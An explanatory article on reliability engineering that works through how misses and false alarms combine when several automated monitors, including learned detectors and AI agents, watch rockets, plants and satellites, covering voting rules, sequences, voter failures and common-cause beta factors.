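# How Errors Combine When Several Automated Monitors Watch a Safety-Critical System

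## What automated monitors do and how they are layered

Automated monitors are devices and programs that read data about a machine and check whether something is wrong with it. The simplest compares one measurement with a fixed limit. The most elaborate are AI agents, which are programs that use a language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) to read data, analyze it, and act or report over several steps. Rockets, aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants all carry monitors because they are safety-critical. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, defines a safety-critical system as one whose failure can harm its users, the public or the environment.

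Any single monitor sometimes makes mistakes, so engineers install several. How well the monitors protect the system together depends on how often each one errs and on whether they err on the same occasions, because two monitors that always fail together protect it no better than one.

### From a hot engine to an abort

An abnormal temperature inside a rocket engine can mean that the combustion chamber is about to explode. Lo, Breckenridge and Johnson (2014), in *Application of Fault Management Theory to the Quantitative Selection*, list engine temperature among the conditions that can trigger an escape from the Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket that NASA built to carry its Orion crew capsule. There are many stages between the abnormal temperature and the escape. Melcher, Cruz and colleagues (2015), in *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, describe these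 stages for a tank pressure, and a temperature reading can pass through the same ones.

A sensor turns the physical quantity into a voltage. Electronics turn the voltage into a number and send it to the flight computers. Software on each computer checks whether the number is credible, because a reading at the very bottom or top of the sensor's range may come from a broken part and not from the engine. The computer discards suspect readings, merges the rest into one value, for instance by averaging, and compares that value with a limit. It recommends an abort only if the value stays past the limit for a preset time, since a brief excursion may be noise. The example rocket's three flight computers do this in parallel, so another rule has to combine their recommendations into a single decision.

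The action depends on how fast the danger is growing. If the crew must leave at once, the rocket sends the capsule an abort recommendation, and the capsule's software starts the escape without waiting for human approval. For slower failures, the rocket sends a warning and the crew decide when to escape. The engines also have redlines, preset limits that trigger an automatic engine shutdown when crossed.

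An error can enter at any of these stages, and its effect can be unintuitive. Melcher and colleagues give a worked example with partly fictitious data. Four sensors measure the pressure in a tank that normally holds 40 pounds per square inch. The computer averages their readings, and an average below 25 triggers an abort. If one sensor fails and reads zero, the average falls to 30, which is still above the threshold. If two fail this way, it falls to 20 and the computer recommends aborting a healthy rocket. If the tank has actually leaked down to 20, a single sensor stuck at the top of its range, at 60, raises the average to 30 and the leak goes unreported. The system can therefore tolerate one dead sensor without a false abort, but one sensor stuck high can hide a real leak. A credibility check can catch the stuck sensor, but the check is also software, and in Melcher and colleagues' calculation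 it adds new ways for the whole chain to fail.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss, or false negative, is a real hazard that the monitor does not report, such as a leaking tank. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of a hazard that is not there, such as one that triggers an abort from a healthy rocket. A false alarm that stops the system automatically is called a spurious trip.

Moving a monitor's alarm limit reduces either false alarms or misses but increases the other. For example, healthy engines might average 600 degrees and failing ones 640, with readings normally distributed around each average and a standard deviation of 10 degrees. A limit of 620 then flags about 2.3% of healthy readings and misses about 2.3% of failing ones. Raising the limit to 630 cuts false alarms to about 0.1% but increases misses to about 16%. Lowering it to 610 increases false alarms to about 16%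 and cuts misses to about 0.1%. Reducing both at once requires a better sensor or model that separates healthy engines from failing ones more sharply.

Adding hardware can also reduce missed detections while increasing false alarms. *Knowing When to Stop* (2018), a NASA training presentation by Fussell and Rahaman, compares one sensor with two when either sensor can trigger an abort. With notional but realistic failure rates, the second sensor cuts the chance of failing to abort from 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 1.7 million. It also doubles the chance of a spurious abort, from 1 in 670,000 to 1 in 330,000, because either sensor can wrongly read high. Some voting rules improve both figures but require more sensors and more complicated software.

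### When stopping is safe

Which error to prefer depends on how much harm a false alarm does, which depends largely on whether the machine has a safe state, a condition in which it can wait without endangering anyone. A rocket on the pad normally has one. On 29 August 2022, during the first attempt to launch SLS, a sensor showed one engine about 40 degrees Fahrenheit warmer than planned, which suggested that the engine had not chilled enough to protect its bearings at ignition. The launch team had no time to determine whether the reading was correct and called off the attempt. Seradata's *SLS maiden launch carrying Artemis I has first attempt scrubbed* (2022) reports that NASA later suspected the sensor. If the engine was cold enough, the only harm from the false alarm was a lost launch attempt.

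Where stopping does so little harm, engineers can set tight limits. For a ground test firing of the SLS core stage in January 2021, they chose cautious limits to protect the flight hardware, and those limits cut the test short, as Klotz reported in *NASA Mulls Next Step After SLS Hot-Fire Abort*.

After liftoff, shutting down a failing engine can still keep it from bursting, but the rocket now needs its engines to keep flying. According to Lo and colleagues, SLS can generally still reach orbit if one main engine stops in the middle or late part of the climb. If one stops near the start, the crew will have to abort eventually, and if two or more stop, the crew must abort immediately. The solid-fuel boosters cannot be shut down once lit. Lo and colleagues therefore count false alarms against each proposed abort trigger, because every trigger adds some chance of aborting a good mission, and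 with it a small extra chance of losing the crew.

Other machines have options between stopping and continuing as normal. In an example from the National Academies, a self-driving car that cannot identify an object ahead should slow down and leave more room, which gives it more time without a full stop.

### Side by side, in sequence, and with a person at the end

Several monitors can check the same machine in parallel, with a voting rule combining their outputs. A two-out-of-three rule, for instance, triggers a response when at least two of the three monitors signal a hazard, so one monitor's missed hazard or false alarm doesn't decide the outcome by itself.

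Monitors can also work in sequence, with one screening or summarising data for the next. On the rocket, for example, the limit applies only to readings that pass the credibility check. *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations* (Campanelli and Hiebl, 2025) describes a longer chain built at the German Aerospace Center. A telemetry agent polls readings from a simulated satellite and checks them against preset rules. A reporting agent uses a language model to summarise the latest values, logged anomalies and recent actions. A procedure agent looks up the relevant instructions, works out a diagnosis and proposes commands. If a fault breaks none of the telemetry agent's rules, it reaches the reporting agent only as unflagged numbers in the latest snapshot, and later stages may still notice it but have nothing directing them to it.

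A human check can follow either arrangement. In the German system, the procedure agent must stop before sending each command and display the command and the reasons for it. No command reaches the satellite until an operator clicks to confirm it. The operator also has live plots of the readings, so their judgment is not limited to what a summary contains.

Real systems combine all of these. On the example rocket, the credibility checks run before the limit checks, the computers run in parallel, and the crew make the final decision on slow failures.

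How much any arrangement helps depends on whether the monitors' errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the probability that another misses the same hazard. Errors are correlated if one miss makes another more likely, as when two monitors rely on the same cable or have the same software fault. In Fussell and Rahaman's model, each sensor fails to trigger an abort once in 120,000 cases. If two of these sensors failed independently, both would fail together about once in 14 billion cases. The presentation gives 1 in 1.7 million, thousands of times more often, because its model allows for shared causes. These figures are not counts of real failures, but Melcher and colleagues reach a similar result for their own example, in which shared causes account for all the leading contributors to both kinds of error and separate random failures hardly matter.

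### Fixed limits, learned detectors and AI agents

Most everyday monitoring of spacecraft still uses fixed limits. *Innovating Space Operations with AI* (Policella, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice in mission control, where each reading has a narrow "soft" limit and a wider "hard" one. Some missions add conditional limits that depend on another reading, for instance because a unit behaves differently in each operating mode. When a reading crosses a limit, the control system alerts the operators. An engineer can tell from such a rule exactly when it will trigger an alert.

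Statistical anomaly detectors use past data to estimate what normal behaviour looks like and flag departures from it. They can pick up patterns that no single limit covers, such as a wheel that oscillates only while a particular instrument is running. Many of them now use machine learning, in which a program adjusts its own parameters to fit examples. These detectors still need a limit, but it applies to a score instead of the raw reading, and setting it still means trading misses against false alarms. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) describes analysts who debug and deploy such detectors and then set the thresholds, while senior subsystem experts identify the fault.

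The drawback of learned monitors is that they are built from examples instead of a written specification. The National Academies point out that learned models favour common cases and make more mistakes in uncommon ones, which is a problem for a monitor because hazards are uncommon. They also cite the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its vision system switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and the car braked late.

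A National Academies committee compares a 5% error rate, which is excellent on a well-known image-labelling test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers require of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose because the first figure counts mistakes per picture, while the second counts failures of a subsystem that may contain several checks. The best image models had also already done better than 5%. These details are far too small to close the gap, which the committee considers essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone. The committee also reports that many current safety standards do not directly address machine learning, and that some forbid certain uses of it.

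Unlike limit checks and learned detectors, an AI agent can read manuals, maintenance records and past fault reports along with the measurements. It can also explain its conclusion in prose and call other tools, including a learned detector or a limit check. But it usually has no single threshold that an engineer can adjust to trade misses for false alarms. Developers change its behavior through training, instructions and the choice of tools, and they have to measure the effect.

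### Where AI already watches machines

European mission control centres use learned models and language models, mostly to assist staff. De Canio, Ntagiou and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence for mission operations automation roadmap* that a satellite health-monitoring suite and an investigation assistant were operational as beta products at the European Space Agency (ESA) operations centre and its German counterpart. ESA lists a model for forecasting spacecraft readings, in use on one mission, and a language-model assistant for finding the root cause of anomalies, in use on two. Controllers use this assistant after something already looks wrong, so it is more an investigation tool than a monitor.

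One of the European projects still relied partly on older methods. Policella and colleagues tried several AI techniques on five years of data to predict faults in the atomic clocks of ground stations. They had too few examples of normal behaviour, and settled on a combination of forecasts, trend checks and ordinary specification limits. When run on past records, this combination detected several real problems about a week early on average, including one the clock team had not noticed at the time.

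Learned models in cars already do more than advise the driver. According to the National Academies, collision warning and lane keeping are standard in today's driver-assistance systems, though the driver must take over when needed. Carmakers also use machine learning in their factories for quality monitoring and predictive maintenance. The National Academies committee names avionics among the fields where engineers are applying deep learning, but for power grids and other infrastructure it mainly describes potential uses.

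AI agents that watch engineering systems are mostly at an earlier stage. *AstroAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI planning for space missions, describes satellite-operations agents that monitor readings, explain anomalies and carry out commands that a human has confirmed, in simulated or operational settings. Much of the recent work is a demonstration of some kind:

- *Automating the Deep Space Network Data Systems* (2025) is a case study on the antennas through which NASA talks to distant probes. Its developers trained a small language model on past fault reports so that it could classify new anomalies.
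- The Aerospace Corporation's *Aerospace and Google prototype AI-assisted monitoring of satellite constellations* (2026) presents a proof of concept that flags odd behaviour across a whole fleet and suggests causes to the engineer on call. In April 2026 its makers still looked forward to operational use.
- *Toward Trainable AI Agents for Satellite Operations*, presented in August 2026, describes an agent that only advises. Its designers tuned the detector to miss little, and tested it on simulated data with artificial faults.

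Some proposed agents would repair faults as well as detect them. *PHOENIX* (2026) proposes a small model on board a satellite that works with several agents on the ground to predict faults and recover from them. It borrows the idea from a factory system in which four cooperating agents responded to machine-tool alarms without human intervention, and it acknowledges that a wrong action in orbit could end the mission. In November, *SatMend* (2026) proposed agents that repair satellite software between contacts with the ground. In August, Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, still described AI help with running large satellite fleets as a future development and asked whether the industry would allow it.

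## How votes and sequences combine independent errors

Combined error rates are easiest to calculate when monitors err independently. Few real monitors are fully independent, but this case shows how a voting rule or a sequence of checks affects errors by itself, and it gives a baseline for judging the effect of shared causes.

Suppose three monitors watch a countdown for a propellant leak, and each misses 1% of real leaks and raises a false alarm in 2% of countdowns that have no leak.

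### Three voting rules

If the countdown stops whenever any one monitor reports a leak, a leak is missed only when all three monitors miss it. Independent probabilities multiply, so this happens to 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of leaks, or one in a million. This rule also causes more false alarms. A safe countdown continues only if none of the three monitors reports a leak, which happens with probability 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1%. The other 5.9% of safe countdowns stop unnecessarily.

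Requiring all three monitors to agree to raise an alarm has the opposite effect. A false alarm now happens only when all three are wrong at once, which occurs in 0.0008% of safe countdowns. But a leak gets through if any one monitor misses it, which happens with 3.0% of leaks.

Under a two-out-of-three rule, a leak goes undetected if exactly two monitors miss it or if all three do. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.030%. The same calculation with each monitor's false-alarm probability of 0.02 gives false alarms in 0.12% of safe countdowns.

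| Rule for stopping | Leaks missed | False alarms in safe countdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 1% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 5.9% |
| Two out of three | 0.030% | 0.12% |
| All three | 3.0% | 0.0008% |

A two-out-of-three vote produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single monitor, and three is the smallest number of monitors that allows this. With two monitors, a single false alarm stops the countdown if one report is enough, and a single miss leaves a fault undetected if both must report.

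Under the any-one rule, an extra sensor can cause more errors than it prevents. Fussell and Rahaman also consider adding a third sensor, which measures a different quantity, to their pair of abort sensors. The chance of failing to abort drops below one in a billion, but the chance of a spurious abort rises from 1 in 330,000 to 1 in 250,000. With software faults included, the total chance of an error rises from 1 in 210,000 to 1 in 190,000, so the third sensor makes the rocket slightly worse if both errors matter equally.

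Voting also needs fairly good monitors. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) analyzed computers built from triplicated parts. If each part works with probability $R$, a majority of three works with probability $3R^2 - 2R^3$, which exceeds $R$ only when $R$ is above one half. Three monitors that each catch 40% of leaks would catch only 35% by majority vote. Voting helps much more when the monitors are good, and halving each monitor's miss rate from 1% to 0.5% cuts the vote's miss rate to about a quarter of its previous level.

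### The general formula

An m-out-of-n vote acts when at least $m$ of $n$ monitors report a hazard. If each raises a false alarm with probability $a$, the vote does so with probability

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \sum_{i=m}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, a^{i} (1-a)^{n-i}$$

where $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ monitors from $n$. A real hazard escapes when fewer than $m$ monitors report it, which means that at least $n-m+1$ of them miss it. If each misses with probability $q$, then

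$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_{i=n-m+1}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, q^{i} (1-q)^{n-i}$$

When errors are rare, the first term makes up nearly all of each sum, so the vote's reliability depends mostly on how many simultaneous errors it takes to defeat it. If $m$ goes up by one, a false alarm takes one more error and a miss takes one fewer. Reducing both false alarms and misses requires more monitors. A three-out-of-five vote fails only when at least three monitors make the same kind of error. With the example's monitors, it misses 0.001% of leaks and stops 0.008% of safe countdowns.

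Votes can also be nested. *Binomial Distribution And The "k-out-of-n" Case*, a reference sheet by Adams from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, describes a spacecraft with four gyroscopes, at least two of which must work. Each gyroscope needs one of its two sensors, and each sensor works with a probability of 0.5255. This gives each gyroscope a 0.775 probability of working and the whole set a 0.962 probability. The sheet says the formula requires a fixed number of independent units with the same probability, and that it does not address common-cause failures.

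Designers of AI systems make the same assumption. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents reliable by majority vote, assumes that errors are independent when the same model answers repeatedly with different random seeds. It also assumes that agents that err will seldom give the same wrong answer, and caps the probability that they all do at one divided by the number of possible wrong answers. This second assumption doesn't help when monitors can only answer "hazard" or "no hazard", because only one wrong answer is possible. The cap is then 100%, and all the monitors that err will agree.

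### Hidden faults and spurious trips

In a process plant, a monitor may wait months for a real hazard, and it may break during that time without anyone noticing. Engineers therefore test it at regular intervals and calculate its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act when needed. The 1% miss rate is one such probability. Vatn (2022), in *TPK4120*, a set of lecture notes on safety systems, derives the probability from the rate $\lambda$ at which hidden dangerous faults arise and the time $\tau$ between tests.

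The monitor works just after a successful test. At time $t$ after the test, the chance that it has a hidden fault is about $\lambda t$, which rises steadily to $\lambda\tau$ just before the next test and averages $\lambda\tau/2$. A monitor with a 1% average therefore has $\lambda\tau = 0.02$, or one hidden fault every fifty years if the plant tests it yearly.

For an m-out-of-n vote whose monitors all undergo testing at the same time, the average becomes

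$$\text{PFD} \approx \binom{n}{n-m+1}\, \frac{(\lambda\tau)^{\,n-m+1}}{n-m+2}$$

where PFD stands for probability of failure on demand. With three monitors this gives $(\lambda\tau)^3/4$ for any one, $(\lambda\tau)^2$ for two out of three, and $3\lambda\tau/2$ for all three. With $\lambda\tau = 0.02$, the results are two in a million, 0.040% and 3.0%. The first two are higher than in the simple calculation (one in a million and 0.030%), although nothing physical connects the monitors. The shared test schedule makes their faults coincide. All three are most likely to have a fault late in the interval, so finding one broken makes it likelier that the others are broken too.

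Staggering the tests reduces this effect. For two monitors where either can act, Vatn shows that testing one halfway between the other's tests cuts the probability of failure on demand by 38%, with no new hardware and no extra tests.

These formulas assume that every test finds every hidden fault. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a guide to applying the main international standard for such systems, gives the example of a protection system with three pressure transmitters, a logic unit and two shutdown valves. When the tests find only 90% of hidden transmitter faults, 98% of logic faults and 85% of valve faults, the system's probability of failure on demand rises from 0.14% to 0.34%.

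False alarms need a different measure, the spurious trip rate, because a plant runs continuously instead of in separate countdowns. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives a general formula. If each monitor starts reporting falsely at rate $s$, and staff take an average time $D$ to repair it, the rate for independent monitors is

$$\text{spurious trip rate} \approx m \binom{n}{m}\, s^{m} D^{\,m-1}$$

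With three monitors and an any-one rule, the rate of false shutdowns is $3s$, since any of the three can stop the plant. Under a two-out-of-three rule, one monitor must fail first, at rate $3s$, and one of the other two must then fail before the first is repaired, with probability $2sD$. The rate of false shutdowns is then $6s^2D$.

The 61508 Association lists a pressure transmitter that has 0.5 safe failures per million hours and takes eight hours to repair. Safe failures are the kind that can cause a trip. If every safe failure causes a false report, three such transmitters would trip the plant about once in 76 years under an any-one rule and about once in nine million years under a two-out-of-three rule. The second figure is unreliable because it assumes that no cable fault, calibration mistake or software error ever affects two transmitters at once. Ye notes that the independent part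 of the formula is usually negligible, and that one engineering handbook keeps only a shared-cause term, $\beta s$, where the beta factor $\beta$ is the share of failures that affect every copy at once.

Engineers sometimes misapply a voting rule when they switch from calculating missed hazards to calculating spurious trips. In a two-out-of-four system, two working monitors are enough to catch a hazard, but three must stay quiet to avoid a spurious trip. According to Ye, the formula in a widely used technical report from the automation society ISA does not account for this difference. The mistake matters for safety as well as cost, because staff can make errors during each restart after a trip, and frequent trips can lead operators to bypass the protection.

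### When every step has to be right

In a sequence, unlike in a vote, every stage must handle a warning correctly, so the probability of success is the product of the stages' probabilities. Engineers call this rule Lusser's law. It means that a system that needs every one of its many parts can be unreliable even if each part is good. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) traces the law to Robert Lusser's analysis of the German V-1 missile in the Second World War. The first ten missiles all failed, even though the builders had tried to use high-quality parts.

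The three monitors in the example could form such a sequence, with each passing on a warning only if it also detects the leak. The probability that all three detect a leak is 0.99³, or 97.0%, so the sequence misses 3.0% of leaks. It has the same miss rate and the same very low false alarm rate as the rule that all three must agree. The calculation no longer applies if a later monitor can see the raw readings and raise an alarm by itself.

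When failures are rare, the failure probabilities of the stages in a sequence roughly add up, so the weakest stage contributes the most to the total. In the 61508 Association's main example, which allows for some shared causes, the probability of failure on demand is 0.024% for the transmitters, 0.0002% for the logic unit and 0.105% for the valves, for a total of 0.129%. Even if the transmitters never failed, more than four fifths of that total would remain.

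Long sequences of AI steps lose reliability quickly under the same law. According to an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly, ten agents in a row, each right 98% of the time, are all right only 81.7% of the time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that at 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps. They treat this figure only as a baseline, because an agent can recover from a mistake.

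Recovery can greatly raise the success rate of a sequence. If each step is right with probability $p$ and a check repairs a fraction $c$ of the errors, the step's effective success rate becomes $p + (1-p)c$. O'Reilly's example has $p = 0.98$ and $c = 0.9$, which gives 99.8% per step and 98.0% over ten steps. These figures are somewhat generous because they assume that the check repairs every error it catches and never spoils a correct result.

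Wang and colleagues model runs in which an error can be caught at a later step. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. In their illustration, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. Under Lusser's law, the chance of completing 100 steps without any error is only 5%. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps without recovery, but about 60% survive if a contaminated run has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again. Multiplying step accuracies therefore gives the right success rate only when a single error ruins the result. When later steps can correct earlier ones, the product can be far too pessimistic, although an uncorrected error can also mislead the steps that follow.

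Engineers can also put a vote inside every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a small language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks and just over a million moves. For each move, the system kept asking the model until one answer led every other by $k$ votes. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and there is a single competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

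$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

If each vote is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without error, and requiring a lead of four gives about a 99% chance. The model in the experiment was wrong roughly once in a thousand answers, and with a lead of three it completed every move correctly.

The result depends on the model not repeating its errors on the same move. In a trial on 10,000 sampled moves, the model answered each move twice and got none wrong both times. But it made so few errors in each round that the trial could have missed a small share that repeat. In the full run, when Meyerson and colleagues counted very long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than would be expected if errors were independent. Discarding such answers removed some of these repeated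 errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting. The puzzle was also an easy setting for this method, because the model received the solution strategy in advance and every move had one checkable right answer.

### The voter's own failures

Something has to count the votes, and it can fail too. If the voter fails with probability $v$, and the monitors' vote would fail with probability $F$, the whole system fails with probability

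$$v + (1-v)F$$

The first term covers a failed voter, and the second covers a working voter that receives too many wrong reports. No improvement to the monitors can bring the total below $v$. In the example, a voter that fails one time in a thousand raises the miss rate of the two-out-of-three rule from 0.030% to 0.13%. A three-out-of-five rule would lower it only to 0.10%. The same formula applies to false alarms, with $v$ as the chance that the voter itself stops a safe countdown.

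An unreliable voter can make a system worse than one with no vote. In the example, the launch team would do better with one monitor and no voter unless the voter fails less than about 0.97% of the time. *N-Modular Redundancy*, course notes from the University of Houston–Clear Lake, shows that in general a single voter with a reliability below 8/9 cannot improve on one unit, however reliable the units are. According to the notes, a voter is normally a simple comparator whose failures hardly matter. That would not hold if the voter were an AI agent that read the monitors' reports and decided what they mean together, and $v$ would then be the agent's own error rate.

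Even conventional voters can affect the risk of error. Fussell and Rahaman compare a single abort sensor with a three-out-of-four vote. Considering only the sensors, the vote reduces the total chance of either error from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 830,000. When software faults are included, it reduces the chance from 1 in 91,000 to 1 in 310,000. The vote is still clearly better, but software accounts for more of the remaining risk than the four sensors do.

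One remedy is to triplicate the voter. In UHCL's example, three units, each with a reliability of 0.9, and a single voter with a reliability of 0.99 have a combined reliability of 0.962. Redundant voters raise this to 0.972. The last stage still needs a single voter because it has to produce one output.

Adding more voters can lower reliability. Lyons and Vanderkulk consider a computer with a 37% chance of completing its task. They split it into modules, triplicate each one, and add voters with a reliability of 0.999. Reliability peaks at about 98.8% with roughly 1,000 modules. Beyond that, the extra voters add more failures than they prevent.

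### How often an alarm is real

The share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate, which is how often the hazard occurs, as well as the monitors' error rates. Suppose that one countdown in 1,000 has a leak. Among 100,000 countdowns, 100 have a leak and 99,900 do not. A single monitor with a false alarm rate of 2% detects 99 of the leaks but also raises about 1,998 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms are real. With a two-out-of-three vote, about 46% of alarms are real.

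| Rule for stopping | Leaks missed per 100,000 countdowns | False alarms per 100,000 countdowns | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 1 | 1,998 | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.0001 | 5,875 | 2% |
| Two out of three | 0.03 | 118 | 46% |
| All three | 3 | 0.8 | 99% |

The shares of alarms that are correct depend heavily on the base rate. If only one countdown in 10,000 has a leak, about 8% of the alarms from the same two-out-of-three vote are correct, even though the monitors are no less accurate.

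The number of missed hazards also depends on the base rate. Melcher and colleagues calculate the chance of a missed abort by multiplying the probability of the dangerous condition by the probability that the trigger fails to detect it. For one monitor in the example, that is 0.001 × 0.01, or one missed leak in 100,000 countdowns. In their own worked figures, they set the probability of the condition to one because a separate analysis covers it, so the results show how often the trigger fails when there is a danger rather than how often a flight has an undetected danger.

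A rule may be worth using even if few of its alarms are real, because a missed leak may do far more harm than a stopped countdown. Compared with two out of three, the any-one rule adds about 5,757 false alarms and prevents 0.03 missed leaks per 100,000 countdowns, so it is worth using only if one missed leak is at least as bad as about 194,000 needless stops. Requiring all three prevents about 117 false alarms but misses almost three more leaks, so it is worth using only if a missed leak is no worse than about 40 needless stops. Between those values, two out of three is the best of the three rules. The range is this wide partly because the calculation assumes that errors are independent, which makes double misses very rare.

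A real countdown also checks for many hazards at once, and an alarm about any one of them stops it. If 100 independent two-out-of-three votes each raise a false alarm in 0.12% of safe countdowns, together they would stop about 11% of them.

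## Why redundant monitors fail together

Redundant monitors usually have a lot in common. They may come from the same manufacturer, sit in the same room, run the same program and depend on the same technician. A single cause can then disable several of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it makes two monitors miss the same problem much more often than they would if they failed independently.

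Engineers model simultaneous failures in two ways. For hardware, they measure what share of past failures affected several parts at once and assume that the future share will be similar. For software, which does not wear out, they look at the situations the programs face, because some are hard enough to make many programs fail at once.

### Root causes and coupling factors

*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a field study from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, divides a shared cause into two parts. The root cause is the most basic reason a part failed, such as a calibration error. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several parts to that cause, such as one technician calibrating all of a tank's level transmitters, which measure the level and send the reading to the control system. If each transmitter had its own technician,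 one person's mistake would disable only one transmitter.

A plant can address either the cause of an error or the coupling that spreads it across monitors. Training the technician makes a calibration error less likely, and splitting the work between two people limits how many monitors one error can affect. Sometimes the plant can change only the coupling. The operator of an offshore platform can't stop sea spray from hitting it, but can shield the flame detectors or move some of them elsewhere.

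Some joint failures come from a part that the redundant units share. Hauge and colleagues describe a plant where several emergency valves closed too slowly during a fire. Investigators found that all of the valves drew hydraulic power from one unit, which had just been overhauled and probably still had air in its lines. Before that finding, the event had looked like a common-cause failure of the valves themselves. Analysts should ideally model such a shared unit separately, with its own failure rate, and do the same for a cable or power supply that several monitors share.

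### The beta factor

K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. It splits the failure rate $\lambda$ of each part in two:

$$\lambda = (1-\beta)\lambda + \beta\lambda$$

The first term covers failures that strike one part alone, and the second covers failures that strike every copy together.

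Suppose that $\beta$ is 10% for the three leak monitors, each of which misses 1% of leaks. Each then misses 0.9% of leaks independently, and all three miss another 0.1% together. If any one report stops the countdown, the miss rate is 0.009³ + 0.001, or about one in 1,000, up from one in a million with independent errors. Under a two-out-of-three rule, the miss rate is about 3 × 0.009² + 0.001, or 0.12%, up from 0.030%. The miss rate falls only under the rule that all three must agree, from 3.0% to 2.8%, because when misses coincide, fewer leaks have at least one monitor missing them.

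False alarms can have shared causes too. If 10% of each monitor's false alarms are shared, the two-out-of-three rule stops 0.30% of safe countdowns instead of 0.12%. Requiring all three monitors to agree stops 0.2% of safe countdowns, compared with almost none when no false alarms are shared.

The shared term doesn't depend on the number of monitors. With $\beta$ at 10%, a hundred monitors would still miss 0.1% of leaks, so redundancy can cut a single monitor's miss rate by at most a factor of ten. To do better, engineers have to lower $\beta$ or improve the individual monitors.

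Testing more often also helps less than it would with independent faults. For a two-out-of-three vote with a time $\tau$ between tests, Rausand and Lundteigen give the probability of failure on demand as

$$\text{PFD} \approx \big((1-\beta)\lambda\tau\big)^2 + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$$

With $\lambda\tau = 0.02$ and $\beta$ at 10%, the probability of failure is 0.13%, compared with 0.040% for independent faults. Testing twice as often cuts the independent-fault term to a quarter but only halves the much larger common-cause term.

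### Causes that strike only some of the monitors

In practice, a shared cause often disables only some of the copies, although the beta-factor model assumes it disables them all. This matters for the choice of voting rule. In an example from Rausand and Lundteigen, shocks hit three devices at random, and each device has a 20% chance of failing in each shock. All three fail in 0.8% of shocks, but at least two fail in 10.4%, so a shock is 13 times as likely to defeat a two-out-of-three vote as a rule that acts on any one device. This shock model is hard to use because engineers would need to know how often shocks occur, including those that break nothing and leave no record.

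SINTEF uses a simpler correction. It defines $\beta$ slightly differently, as the chance that a second monitor has failed through a shared cause when a particular monitor has failed. When two have failed, SINTEF sets the chance that the third has also failed at one half, based on expert judgment. If each monitor fails with probability $q$, all three fail together with probability $0.5\beta q$, and each of the three possible pairs fails without the third with the same probability. An any-one rule is defeated only when all three fail, so its shared term is $0.5\beta q$. A two-out-of-three vote is defeated when all three fail or when any of the three pairs fails, so its shared term is the sum of those four probabilities, $2\beta q$.

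| Assumption about the three monitors | Leaks missed, any one of three | Leaks missed, two out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.0001% | 0.030% |
| Beta factor of 10%, all copies fail | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Beta factor of 10%, SINTEF's correction | 0.05% | 0.23% |

The correction nearly doubles the miss rate of the two-out-of-three vote. It also reduces the benefit of adding monitors. For a three-out-of-five vote, SINTEF's multiplier is 1.6, which gives a miss rate of 0.16%. With the correction, going from two out of three to three out of five cuts misses by less than a third, compared with a factor of about 30 under independence.

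Analysts of US nuclear plants mostly use a related measure, the alpha factor. For a group of $m$ parts, $\alpha_k$ is the share of failure events in which exactly $k$ parts fail from the same cause:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of such events. Because this counts events instead of parts, it is smaller than a beta factor for the same data. Suppose that 100 failure events occur in pairs of pumps, and that 98 disable one pump and two disable both. Then $\alpha_2$ is 2%. But 102 pumps failed in total, and four of them failed in a shared event, so $\beta$ is about 4%.

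### What plants have measured

For a long time, the oil and gas industry took its beta factors mostly from expert judgment and nuclear data. To measure them, Hauge and colleagues worked with staff who knew the equipment to review about 12,000 maintenance records from six Norwegian installations. They looked at dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test or a real hazard reveals them. They counted a common-cause event when several similar parts failed from the same cause at about the same time.

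| Equipment | Number of units | Hidden dangerous failures | Of these, in common-cause events | Suggested beta factor | Value in the 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas detectors | 2,239 | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 5,921 | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 1,746 | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

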